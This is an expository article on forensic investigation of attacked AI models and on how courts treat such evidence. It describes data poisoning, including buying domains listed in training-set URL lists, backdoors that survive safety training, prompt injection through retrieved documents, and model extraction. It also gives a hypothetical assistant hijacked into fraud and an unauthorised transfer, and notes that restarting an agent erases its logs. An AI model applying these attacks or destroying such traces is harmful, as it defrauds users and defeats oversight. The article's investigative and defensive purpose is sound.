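# Securing Evidence After an Attack on an AI Model

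## Attacks on AI models and the traces they leave

AI forensics is the investigation of an AI system after an incident such as an attack, an accident or a harmful decision. Investigators try to establish what the system did, what caused it and who is responsible, and their findings must withstand challenge before a court or a regulator. They work from traces, which are records or remnants that show what happened to a system, whether or not anyone kept them on purpose. Examples include a line in a log, a planted document, a file with the wrong date and a value left in a chip's memory.

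Many authors use the term "AI forensics" for the use of AI to help with ordinary detective work. *Towards AI forensics* (Schneider and Breitinger, 2023) calls this "AI for digital forensics", which includes using a model to spot a faked video or estimate a person's age from a photograph. The paper distinguishes it from "digital forensics for AI", in which the model itself is examined. An attack on a model calls for this second kind of work, and "AI forensics" refers to it from here on.

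### How a deployed model produces an answer

A model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which determine how it behaves. Training sets the weights, and answering a question ordinarily does not change them. A simple network layer multiplies a list of input numbers $x$ by a grid of weights $W$, adds a further set of learned numbers $b$ and applies a fixed function $f$. The output, $f(Wx + b)$, becomes the input of the next layer. Developers usually save the weights and the network's layout together in one model file. Edwards, McCullough and colleagues (2022), in *On Exploring the Sub-domain of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Model Forensics*, point out that such a file contains none of the code its programmers wrote. Malicious behavior can therefore be hidden in the weights, where someone reading the program code would not find it.

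A language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots, produces each answer from its weights and its context window, which is the full text it is given for that answer. Ordinary software assembles this text from the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the conversation so far, and often passages from a retrieval store (a searchable collection of documents). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, illustrates this with a financial assistant. When a user asks about a company's cash flow, the software adds documents on the company's results to the context before the model replies. Instructions and documents reach the model through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of these systems' weaknesses to this shared channel, and compare it to the decades-old flaw that lets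 attackers slip commands into a database through a web form.

Some models, called agents, can also take actions. The model proposes a step, such as a search or a payment, and the surrounding software carries it out through programs called tools. The software then adds the result to the context window, and the model uses the longer text to propose its next step.

Large models need specialised chips, called accelerators, to run their computations. While a model is generating an answer, the accelerators' memory holds the activations, which are the intermediate values that each layer computes, and the key-value cache, which stores earlier results so that the chip doesn't have to process the same text twice. The model produces the answer piece by piece, usually choosing each piece with some randomness. Microsoft warns in its advice on responding to AI incidents that a prompt that produces harmful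 output today may produce something different tomorrow.

A good deal of conventional software surrounds the model. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) note in *FALC*, a catalogue of the traces that AI systems produce, that people who think they are talking directly to a model are using a web interface, a program that checks their input and another that processes the output. Each of these can keep its own records.

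Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, describe a hypothetical incident at a regulated financial advisory firm that runs an assistant built on another company's language model. The assistant works with a system prompt, a retrieval store and a history of its dealings with customers. It can also move money through a transaction tool, which first applies the firm's automatic rules, called policy checks. Within a few weeks its advice changes until it is steering clients to a fraudulent product, and in the end it makes a transaction that nobody authorised. The cause could be poisoned training examples, a corrupted entry in the retrieval store, instructions hidden in something the assistant read, an update to the model, or a weakness in the transaction tool's checks. A client who sees only the bad advice cannot tell which of these caused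 it.

### What each attack leaves behind

Data poisoning means planting material in training data or a retrieval store so that the model later misbehaves. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) gives the example of fake reviews that make a model favour certain products. An attacker may not have to break in, because some publishers distribute training sets as lists of web addresses. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker could buy some of the listed domains and replace the pages. The planted samples stay in the dataset as a trace, and its change history may show when they were added. They are hard to find because nobody can read a large training set by hand, and Staeves and colleagues judge automated searches for anomalies too unreliable to use. In a retrieval store, the planted document stays readable as text until someone edits or deletes it.

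A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Attackers can install one by poisoning the training data or by publishing a model that already contains it. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and additional safety training. The main trace is in the model's weights, but it is spread across numbers that a person cannot interpret by reading them. The trigger may also survive in a logged input. Without the trigger, an investigator can test the model at length and see nothing wrong.

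In a prompt injection attack, the attacker gives the model instructions by typing them in as a user or by hiding them in a web page or document that the software later fetches. The attack does not change the model's weights. Its traces are the injected text in the context window and any tool calls that text caused. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, a government body, warns that without logs of prompts, tool calls and retrieved sources, it can be hard to prove how an attacker manipulated the system.

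Other manipulated inputs carry no instructions and exploit the way a model classifies its input. The Coalition for Secure AI mentions tape on a speed-limit sign that makes a car's autopilot read 85 miles per hour as 35. The manipulated input remains as a trace if the system logged it. Edwards and colleagues suggest attacking the suspect model with inputs generated by well-known algorithms and, if it proves vulnerable, checking the logged inputs for the same kind of manipulation.

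Model extraction means copying a model's abilities by sending it many queries and training another model on the answers. The resulting model differs from the original but can perform about as well. The attack leaves traces in the victim's query records and in the copy's behaviour. Staeves and colleagues add that usage and billing records can give early signs of misuse, and may be the only evidence available when investigators cannot access the model itself.

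An attacker with access to the servers can steal or replace the model file without querying the model. A replacement may show up as a download command in the system logs, or as a modification date that matches no authorised update. Theft is harder to notice because copying a file does not change it, so its traces are in access logs and records of network traffic.

Investigators should not assume that an attack occurred. Edwards and colleagues imagine a medical system that recommends for or against surgery and suddenly starts giving bad advice, after which several patients die. Someone may have replaced the model or gradually poisoned it, or the model may have been malicious from the start and lain dormant. But the cause could also be a library update, a mistake in a recent change to the code that prepares patient data, or new input features that made the model less accurate. Dehghantanha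 and Homayoun likewise list "benign but harmful behavior" among the possible causes, as the null hypothesis.

### Copies, hashes and custody

A trace is weak evidence if the other side can plausibly suggest that the investigator altered it. The standard precaution is to work from a verified copy. The investigator computes a hash of the original file, a short number that changes if any bit of the file changes, then copies the file and computes the hash of the copy. If the hashes match, the copy is exact. The investigator analyzes the copy and leaves the original untouched, so anyone who later doubts the findings can repeat the calculation. Investigators also keep a chain of custody, the documented history of who held each piece of evidence, when, and what they did to it. These practices predate AI. Edwards and colleagues take their definition of digital forensics, which includes data integrity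 and a strict chain of custody, from the *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* by Kent, Chevalier and colleagues (2006).

A hash cannot show whether a file was changed before the hash was computed. If an attacker swaps a model file on Monday and an investigator first hashes it on Friday, the hash identifies the attacker's file. Operators can therefore hash their production models in advance, store the hashes offline and regularly compare them with the files in use, a defence that Edwards and colleagues call typical. This is part of forensic readiness, which means making sure before any incident that the system will record and keep the needed traces.

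Weights and training sets suit this treatment because they are static files. Much else in a deployed system changes, as people add and remove documents in a retrieval store, an agent's memory grows, and operators adjust settings. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise taking a dated snapshot of each and accepting that it shows only one moment. Behaviour is harder to capture, because even a perfectly preserved model may answer differently on the next run, and a provider may update or retire the model before investigators arrive. Dehghantanha and Homayoun see a need for version attestation, meaning verifiable, time-stamped proof of which model version and settings produced a given output.

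Police can seize a laptop, but a model on rented cloud servers may be spread over many machines that other customers share, so the investigator depends on the cloud company's staff to copy it. Edwards and colleagues think this weakens the chain of custody, even before a court applies its own rules of admissibility.

### The beginnings of the field

Baggili and Behzadan (2019), in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, gave the first working definition of AI forensics as the scientific and legal tools, techniques and protocols for handling digital evidence "pertaining to failures in AI-enabled systems". They divided the field by what the investigator examines. Training forensics covers the data and the training process, substrate forensics the underlying hardware and software, application forensics the product built around the model, and model forensics the model itself. Model forensics includes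 questions such as whether a model is authentic, whether it contains a hidden backdoor, and who made it. They called identifying a model's maker "model ballistics", after matching a bullet to a gun. They also complained that researchers in AI safety and computer forensics were not working together.

*Towards AI Forensics* (Schneider and Breitinger, 2020) examines AI systems that are "malicious by design". In its example, an attacker buys a parcel drone, changes its objective so that it drops its load on a person, and then resets it to its original state. An investigator who seizes the drone must determine whether the AI system caused the incident, and why. Even in this simple case, random starting values, the random order of training examples and small hardware irregularities make it difficult to rebuild the exact model that did the damage. Schneider and Breitinger used a fictitious case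 because they knew of no publicly disclosed real one.

Staeves and colleagues object that the 2019 definition leaves out systems that hold evidence without having failed, such as one a criminal used as a tool. It would also exclude a stolen model, which keeps working normally for its owner. Their own scheme groups traces by where they originate, in seven stages: governance and quality assurance, data acquisition, data preparation, model development, integration into a larger product, deployment, and use. They deliberately leave the stages unordered so that investigators who suspect an attack at one stage still examine the others. For example, a payment record from the purchase of a dataset may identify the source of poisoned data long after the model has gone into service. They tested the scheme on one real investigation, the US National Transportation Safety Board's inquiry into a crash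 of an Uber self-driving test car, and were able to classify all 30 AI-related traces in the public file. This case shows that investigators can apply the scheme, but Staeves and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show the scheme is complete for other kinds of system.

### Who can reach which trace

Which traces an investigator can obtain depends on their access, so Dehghantanha and Homayoun sort investigations into three types. White-box access means having the model and its training records, as the company that built the model typically does. Grey-box access means having only the logs and settings of the deployed system, including the prompts, the retrieval store and the records of tool calls. Firms that deploy someone else's model usually have this type of access, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider the most common. Black-box access means seeing only inputs and outputs, and outside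 regulators tend to start with it. Real cases do not always fit these types, since an investigator may have the weights without the training data, or the logs without the system prompt.

The meanings of "white box" and "grey box" vary between sources. Schneider and Breitinger call a system "white box" if its source code is available, and "grey box" if it is compiled but an investigator can watch its use of memory. Vassilev and colleagues use the terms to describe how much the attacker knows.

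Three parties investigate the advice assistant, each with different access. The model provider copies and signs the weights and the fine-tuning data. It then applies training-data attribution, a group of methods for estimating which training examples contributed to an output, and links the steering to poisoned fine-tuning examples. The firm holds the serving logs, prompts, customer history, retrieval store, tool calls and policy-check logs. It compares them and finds that the suspicious retrieval entry does not reproduce the behaviour by itself and that the policy checks ran as configured. These findings count against two of the suspected causes and point toward the model, which the firm cannot inspect. The regulator has the reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over. It saves transcripts and version labels, and later learns that the provider has already updated the model. Using a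 surrogate, a model built to imitate the original, the regulator can show that the harmful advice was systematic, but not whether the cause lay in the model or in its inputs.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade the provider's conclusion as high confidence, the firm's as medium and the regulator's as low. The ranking is plausible, but the scenario is fictional and they chose its outcome. Elsewhere in the same work they describe attribution methods for large models as often approximate, sensitive to assumptions and hard for outsiders to reproduce, which is difficult to square with "high confidence". The provider would also have an interest in the result, since it held the poisoned data. An investigator with better access can examine more evidence, but other people have less opportunity to check the conclusion.

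### Which traces disappear first

Investigators of ordinary computers have long used an order of volatility, which ranks traces by how soon they disappear. A widely used version from 2002 starts with the processor and memory and ends with archived media. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a nine-layer counterpart for AI systems, ordered from the most fleeting traces to the most durable.

| | Trace | What recovery depends on |
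|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accelerator memory: activations and key-value cache | Instruments in place before the incident; the next request may overwrite it |
| 2 | The context window as the model received it | A log or an interception at the moment of serving |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | A capture already running at the time |
| 4 | Ordinary memory of the server and the agent software | A memory image, which present tools interpret poorly |
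| 5 | Logs of requests, responses and routing | Whether anyone had switched logging on |
| 6 | Retrieval store | A snapshot before the contents change |
| 7 | Saved agent memory and records of tool calls | Whether the agent software keeps them |
| 8 | Weights and checkpoints (copies saved during training) | Possession; the files themselves are stable |
| 9 | Training data and the history of how the model came about | Cooperation from the original developer, in most cases |

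The rule that goes with the ranking is to collect the most volatile trace within reach first, even when a durable one would be stronger evidence. For the firm with the advice assistant, this means saving logged contexts and freezing the retrieval store before anything else. The rule can conflict with efforts to stop the harm. The Coalition for Secure AI's response plan includes rolling back to an earlier model and cleansing data, and either step may destroy the evidence of what happened if the firm doesn't take a snapshot first.

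The table also shows a mismatch that Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the volatility-reachability inversion. Evidence in the upper layers passes through systems that the harmed firm may control, but it is lost unless someone arranged beforehand to record it. Evidence in the lower layers lasts for years and often provides the best explanation of a poisoned or backdoored model, but the provider usually holds it. The party harmed first is therefore often the least able to find the cause.

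How much this matters depends on the attack. After a prompt injection, the decisive trace is the context window, which a firm with good logs can retrieve on its own. After poisoning in training, the firm's logs may record the symptoms in great detail but not the source. A firm that runs a model with downloadable weights is somewhat better off because it holds the eighth layer itself, though it may still lack the ninth.

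Dehghantanha and Homayoun present their workflow as "a first scaffold, not a validated standard". Nobody has tested it on a body of real investigations, and some of its steps rely on capabilities that are still immature, especially the preservation of evidence by an investigator with black-box access.

Staeves and colleagues would start the analysis with audit results, version histories and other ordinary documents, and treat the weights as a last resort, because they find that established methods work well on the material surrounding a model and poorly on the model itself. In the case of the advice assistant, an investigator would study the provider's release history and test results before trying to interpret the weights. This order of analysis seems sounder for an investigator short of time, but it is no reason to delay securing the weights. Storing a hashed copy of them is far easier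 than interpreting them, and the provider may not keep the old version for long.

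## What courts require of a digital record

Once an investigator has secured a log or a model file, someone must persuade a court to rely on it. The item is authentic if it is what the party offering it claims, such as the firm's own log for a given afternoon. It is admissible if the judge or jury may consider it at all, and its weight is how far it convinces them. When an expert draws conclusions from the item, the court must also decide whether the expert's method is reliable. An item can satisfy one of these requirements and fail another. For example, a log from a server with a wrong clock may be authentic and still give the wrong time.

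Statutes and court rules set out what a party has to prove but give less guidance on how a judge would treat evidence from an attacked model. In *A new day has dawned*, the cybersecurity lawyer Gold (2026) notes that courts have little experience with claims that someone poisoned a model or stole a trade secret by extracting a model's weights.

### The American rules

US federal courts apply the Federal Rules of Evidence. Federal agencies have more latitude. In a formal hearing, they may receive any documentary evidence and need only exclude what is irrelevant, immaterial or repetitive.

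To authenticate an item under Rule 901, a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine, even if the judge isn't convinced. For a computer record, Rule 901(b)(9) lets the party do this by describing the system that made the record and showing that the system "produces an accurate result".

Authenticating a digital record used to require a technician's testimony in court, unless the other side agreed to waive it. Since December 2017, a qualified person can certify the facts in writing instead. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, such as a server log, and the certificate explains how the system produces them accurately. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, and the certificate usually reports that the hashes of the original and the copy match. The other side must receive written notice and a fair chance to inspect the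 record and the certificate.

Neither certificate proves that the content is true. Furman (2026), the judge who chairs the committee that drafts these rules, quotes the official note to Rule 902(13) in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*: certification "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable". Rule 901(b)(9) is less clear on this point because its word "accurate" suggests reliability. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* describes a committee memo that criticised the rule for this but warned that repealing it could disrupt the authentication of simple machine records.

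An authentic record may still be inadmissible as hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Rule 803(6) makes an exception for business records. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied its information, at about the time of the event, and the business must have kept such records as a regular practice. The exception does not apply if the opponent shows that the source or the method of preparation is untrustworthy.

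Under Rule 702, the party calling an expert must show that it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court said judges can consider whether a method can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether specialists generally accept it. Judges may weigh these factors differently in different cases.

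Conventional computer forensics fits this list fairly well. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) recovered readable prompt histories from programs that run language models on a personal computer, and argues that the procedure suits *Daubert* because others can repeat it. Repeating the procedure shows that the files exist and where the program keeps them, but it doesn't test any theory about why the model gave a particular answer.

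### Log entries and a model's explanations

A single log from the advice assistant can contain very different kinds of entries, and the legal question for each depends on what a party wants to prove with it.

| Entry | What it might prove | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| The software's record of a transfer at 14:02:10 | The transfer happened then | Did the logging software work correctly? |
| A client's message that they never approved the transfer | The client did not approve it | Does a hearsay exception apply? |
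| Instructions hidden in a retrieved document | The instructions reached the model | Is the logged text genuine and complete? |
| The model's recommendation of a product | The client received that advice | Is the logged text genuine and complete? |
| The model's explanation of the transfer | Why the transfer happened | Is there any reliable basis for believing it? |

Ordinary logging code writes a line to a log when a defined event occurs. A programmer can read the code, trigger the event again and check the resulting line. Courts generally do not treat such output as hearsay, because no person made a statement. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court applied this reasoning to a map marker that Google Earth had automatically placed and labelled with coordinates. The court added that a marker placed and labelled by hand would have been hearsay.

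A model's explanation also comes from a machine, but it resembles a witness's opinion. If the assistant writes that it made a transfer because of an instruction in a document, the log can prove that the assistant produced those words but not that they are correct. Researchers dispute how well such explanations match the causes of an output. The explanation could still provide a lead, for instance by naming a document that the investigator then finds in the retrieval store.

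Lawyers disagree about which rule should govern machine opinions. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Bellin looks to hearsay law for a solution. The committee Furman chairs thinks hearsay law fits poorly, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. It sees expert testimony as a closer parallel.

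### One log export, step by step

Suppose the advisory firm traces its unauthorised transaction to a contractor's document in the retrieval store, and sues the contractor for planting hidden instructions in it. The firm offers an export from its serving log, which records that the software retrieved the document at 14:02:07, the model requested a transfer at 14:02:09, and the transaction tool carried it out at 14:02:10. The export also contains the document's text, the client's later complaint and the model's explanation.

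The judge first considers relevance, which the firm can easily show here because the sequence makes its account more probable. For authenticity, the firm must identify the item exactly, as the entries that its serving software wrote between 14:00 and 14:10 that day. An engineer certifies under Rule 902(13) how the software creates entries and sets the time. If the firm copied the log file bit for bit, a second certificate under Rule 902(14) can report that the hashes of the copy and the original match.

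However, an export is often not an exact copy. Converting database entries into a spreadsheet produces a new file with a different hash, so the firm also needs evidence that the conversion kept every relevant field and entry.

The contractor may reply that the firm's administrators could have edited the log. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VCT*, describe the same weakness in chat records already used in American cases, including *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*. The authenticity of those records rests on seized devices, later admissions or an assumption that nobody altered the platform's logs. Users can also edit prompts and regenerate answers, so an export may show only one version of a conversation. The mere possibility of editing would probably not make the firm's log inadmissible under Rule 901, but it could reduce the log's weight. Evidence that an administrator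 opened the log that night would be more damaging.

The judge then considers hearsay entry by entry. The retrieval and transfer lines contain no human statement, so they are not hearsay. The hidden instructions are commands, and the firm offers them to show what reached the model, so their truth doesn't matter. The client's complaint is hearsay if the firm uses it to prove that the client never approved the transfer. The business-records exception would not normally cover it, because a client has no business duty to report accurately to the firm. The firm should call the client as a witness.

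If the firm's security team later added a note reading "prompt injection confirmed", that note needs separate treatment, because a report written mainly for a lawsuit may not qualify as a business record. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court rejected a railroad's accident report on this ground, reasoning that the railroad's business was running trains, not litigation. A firm that documents every incident the same way, whether or not it expects a lawsuit, has a better argument that its notes are business records.

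Finally, the firm wants to show that the document caused the transfer. The log line shows only that the model received the document two seconds before the request. An employee can explain the log fields from experience on the job, but a conclusion about causation requires specialised knowledge and therefore an expert under Rule 702. The expert would need to address other explanations, such as a genuine request from the client or a fault in the policy checks. The model's own explanation adds little unless the expert can support it independently. If the judge admits the export and the expert's testimony, the jury decides how much weight to give them.

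### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on an AI system. It does not clearly apply when a party offers AI output without an expert, either with a certificate or through an employee who merely "pressed the button", as Furman puts it. In the firm's case, that employee might present an AI monitoring product's finding that the log contains a prompt injection. Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to such output.

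The rule is not in force. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. The comment period ended in February 2026, and on 7 May the committee decided not to advance the rule. Furman explains that members revised the draft and wanted technology experts to examine it first. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether the rule was necessary, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that even if the rule were revived, it would be more than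 three years before any version could take effect.

The published version covered "machine-generated evidence". Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that this phrase, taken literally, includes any computer printout. The revised draft refers instead to artificial intelligence, which it defines as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. That definition would seem to cover the advice assistant but not an ordinary log writer. The revision also requires notice to the other side and ordinarily an expert, although a court could accept other proof of reliability in exceptional circumstances.

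Supporters of proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 want to stop parties from using AI to avoid the scrutiny a human expert would face. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule for this reason, according to its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*. Furman reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association believe the problem already exists, especially in criminal cases. The American Bar Association opposes the rule, calling it redundant because existing expert rules already handle complex computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation, another opponent, fears the rule would encourage parties to offer unreliable AI evidence. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that law professor Andrea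 Roth answered a similar objection by pointing out that the current rules already let parties offer AI evidence without an expert.

Roth's answer is persuasive, and the example of the button-pressing employee shows that the rule is not entirely redundant. But the delay should matter little to someone investigating an attack on a model, who will usually need an expert to prove causation anyway. Under the draft's explanatory note, judges would consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. The note may be useful before any rule exists, because a lawyer could raise the same points under Rule 702 today.

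The committee is also holding a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve for deepfakes. A party alleging that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to present enough evidence to support that finding. The party offering the item would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than Rule 901 now sets. The draft's definition includes synthetic text, so the rule could cover a forged chat log. The committee has seen little need for the rule so far. Only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced a deepfake challenge, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

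### Statistical findings and error rates

Gold contrasts the log entries of a conventional break-in with the probabilistic evidence that an attacked model leaves. A poisoned model's outputs may shift in ways that resemble normal drift, and each query in an extraction attack may look legitimate. Gold expects this evidence to test the *Daubert* standard. The contrast is a little too sharp, since prompt injection can leave readable text in a log, and courts already hear probabilistic evidence about DNA. Still, a finding about how a model tends to behave needs more explanation than a log entry that records one event.

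Suppose an expert runs 200 test conversations on each of two versions of the advice assistant, one from before a suspected poisoning and one from after. The old version recommends the fraudulent product in 4 conversations and the new version in 60. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But a new system prompt could have caused it, or the expert could have chosen unusual test questions, so the expert must justify the comparison before the numbers mean much.

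A client then has to connect the general finding to the specific advice they received. In the tests, the recommendation rate rose from 2% to 30%. If the tests resemble the client's conversation, about $(30-2)/30$, or 93%, of such recommendations by the new version would be due to the change. American courts have used similar reasoning in drug injury cases, where some judges require evidence that a drug more than doubled the risk before they accept that it probably caused a particular injury. The calculation does not show who made the change.

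No federal rule sets a maximum error rate. Under *Daubert*, judges consider the known or potential rate, and the draft note to Rule 707 mentions validation studies showing a "low rate of error" without giving a number. Courts have admitted methods with error rates that are far from negligible, such as matching cartridge cases to guns. In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reviewed a study of this method and estimated that examiners made one false match in 66 conclusive comparisons, though the true rate could be as high as one in 46. Courts have continued to admit these comparisons, although some limit how confidently the examiner may state a match.

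An expert testifying about an attacked model should expect separate questions about false alarms and missed attacks, because they harm different parties. Suppose a detection method flags 95% of poisoned models and 5% of clean ones. If 50 of every 1,000 misbehaving models are poisoned, the method will flag about 48 poisoned models and 48 clean ones. Without other evidence, a flagged model is as likely to be clean as poisoned. The flag alone would therefore not meet the American civil standard, which requires a claim to be more likely true than false.

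Measuring a low error rate also takes many tests. If a method raises no false alarms on $n$ independent clean models, the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is about $3/n$. Thirty clean models can therefore support only a claim that the rate is below about 10%, and a claim that it is below 1% needs about 300. Few laboratories could train 300 large models, so they would probably test small ones. The opponent can then argue that the results don't carry over to large models. Under the draft note to Rule 707, a court would likewise consider whether validation took place in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case.

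When nobody can explain how an AI process reached its result, the note advises judges to find in most cases that the process has not been proven reliable. It allows an exception if an expert explains that the training and validation studies establish a low error rate. Good test results could therefore make up for an incomplete explanation, provided the tests match the case.

### Free evaluation in Germany

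German civil courts have far fewer rules that keep evidence out. Under section 286 of the Code of Civil Procedure, judges consider the hearings and all the evidence, then decide by their free conviction whether a claim is true. They must give their reasons in the judgment. Section 261 of the Code of Criminal Procedure likewise lets criminal courts evaluate evidence freely. Because Germany has no civil jury to protect from misleading material, doubts about a log usually affect how much weight judges give it, not whether they consider it.

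A German civil court would normally treat the firm's log export as an object for inspection. If an electronic document has a qualified electronic signature, the court presumes that the signer issued it unless the opponent casts doubt on this with specific facts. An unsigned export carries no such presumption. The judge would weigh the hash, the engineer's testimony and the gaps in the log together, usually with the help of a court-appointed expert.

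German courts evaluate evidence freely, but they still apply a high standard of proof. In the 1970 *Anastasia* case, the Federal Court of Justice required a practical degree of certainty that silences doubt without completely excluding it. This is stricter than the American civil standard. A statistical finding that poisoning was 55% likely might narrowly satisfy an American jury, but it would ordinarily fail in Germany without further evidence.

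### The English presumption and the Horizon convictions

English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. In criminal cases, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require the party relying on a computer record to prove that the computer had operated properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, considered this burdensome and recommended repeal. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and the older common-law presumption took its place.

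The presumption helps a party with an ordinary log, because nobody has to prove in every case that the computers worked properly. It also requires the opposing party to find evidence of a fault, often in a system it cannot examine.

Between 1999 and 2015, UK courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, in cases that relied on data from the Post Office's Horizon accounting system. Horizon showed money missing from branches, and prosecutors, most often the Post Office itself, charged the managers with theft, fraud or false accounting. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs had caused false shortfalls and that staff at the supplier, Fujitsu, could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and a 2024 Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more.

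The Court of Appeal put much of the blame for these convictions on the Post Office's failure to investigate Horizon's faults and disclose them to defendants, so the presumption was only part of the cause. With records of those faults, defendants could have challenged the presumption. The two problems made each other worse, because the presumption placed the first burden on defendants, who lacked the evidence to meet it. A client of the advice assistant would face a similar difficulty if only the model provider knew about a faulty update.

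In 2020, the barrister Paul Marshall and colleagues proposed that a party relying on computer evidence should first disclose known errors, audits and records of changes to the system. If these raised doubts, that party would have to prove that the faults had not affected the evidence. For an AI service, the disclosure could include model updates, changes to the system prompt and failures in logging.

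Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice sought evidence on reforming the presumption in criminal cases. It suggested that the reform focus on evidence that software generates and exclude material that a device merely captures, such as text messages and photographs. The presumption was still in force when the consultation closed. An AI service's log would be hard to classify this way because it contains both captured text, such as the client's message, and software-generated material, such as the result of a policy check.

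## What deployed AI systems record

Whether an AI system keeps a log depends on the program, its version and its settings. Researchers study this by installing a program on a clean machine, using it according to a script and searching the disk for changes. The results show where that version writes its records, but a particular company may have configured the program differently, and a later update can make the results out of date.

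### Programs that run a model locally

Murtuza applied this method to Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp, three programs that run downloadable language models on a personal computer. Murtuza installed August 2025 versions on Windows 11 and Ubuntu Linux, six test environments in all, and copied each disk before and after installation. On every machine, Murtuza entered the same ten prompts, some containing unique keywords, then shut the machine down and searched its disk for them.

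LM Studio kept the most, saving each conversation as a readable file. These files contained all ten prompts and answers, the times, the model's name and the settings. Ollama's history file contained every prompt typed at the command line but none of the answers. llama.cpp keeps no history of its own, so prompts survived only if the user had included them in the command that started the program, which the operating system saves in its command history. When the user typed prompts after starting llama.cpp, the search recovered nothing. In that case, the only source may be a copy of the computer's memory or of the disk space that the operating system uses as extra memory.

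The test used only ten prompts, but these programs write their history files in a fixed way, so more prompts would probably have given the same result.

Murtuza was considering a suspect's computer, but the same files matter when someone attacks a model that a company runs itself. In that case, Ollama's history file has a serious gap. It omits prompts that other software sends through a programming interface, which is how a product built on Ollama sends them. Ollama's server log can show when these requests arrived, but it may contain their text only if someone has turned on detailed logging. LM Studio keeps a separate history of all requests, including those from other software.

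Investigators can more easily establish which model was on the machine. Ollama stores hashes of each model's parts, which an investigator can compare with hashes of the parts on the disk. LM Studio's folder names identify the publisher and the model even if the user renames the weights file.

Some traces remain after a user tries to delete them. LM Studio can leave descriptive files after a user removes a model, and uploaded documents may remain after the conversation is deleted. LM Studio also caches the text it extracts from these documents. If an uploaded document contained hidden instructions and was later deleted, the cache may hold the only remaining copy of its text. Ollama erases a model's parts once no installed model needs them, and a user can delete its history and log like any other file. Even then, Windows keeps its own record that the program ran. Murtuza's recovery test covered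 only the prompt and chat histories, so its perfect scores do not apply to these other traces.

### The OpenClaw agent

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that gives a language model access to a user's messaging apps, files and command line. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) read its source code and ran it in a Debian Linux virtual machine. They copied the disk after each action, such as installing the agent or giving it a task. By comparing consecutive copies, they found which files each action had created, changed, renamed or deleted, and they checked the files' contents against what they had typed. They did not examine memory or network traffic.

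They sort the traces into five groups, which they call planes.

| Plane | Question | Examples in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition | How did the agent reach its decision? | Reasoning text or summaries, if the model provider supplies them |
| Identity and configuration | What was the agent, and what could it do? | Settings and their backups, personality files, credentials |
| Knowledge and recall | What did the agent know? | Daily memory notes, user profile, searchable memory index |
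| Communication | Who exchanged what with the agent? | Messages, sender details, received files |
| Actions and effects | What did the agent do? | Tool calls and results, scheduled tasks and their run history |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun summarise the planes as context, configuration, execution, model interaction and scheduling, but the published study uses the names in the table.

The most valuable trace is the session transcript, a file that covers several planes. For every tool call, OpenClaw records the tool's name, the arguments and an identifier, followed by the result and its time. An investigator can therefore follow an action back to the message that preceded it. If the agent used a tool to read a web page with hidden instructions, the page's text should be in the transcript as the tool's result.

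When someone deletes a conversation, OpenClaw keeps the transcript's contents but adds the time of deletion to its file name and removes the conversation from its index. OpenClaw deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old whenever it starts or its logging settings change, so restarting the agent after an attack can destroy evidence. A tool call that appears in these logs but not in the transcript suggests that someone edited the transcript.

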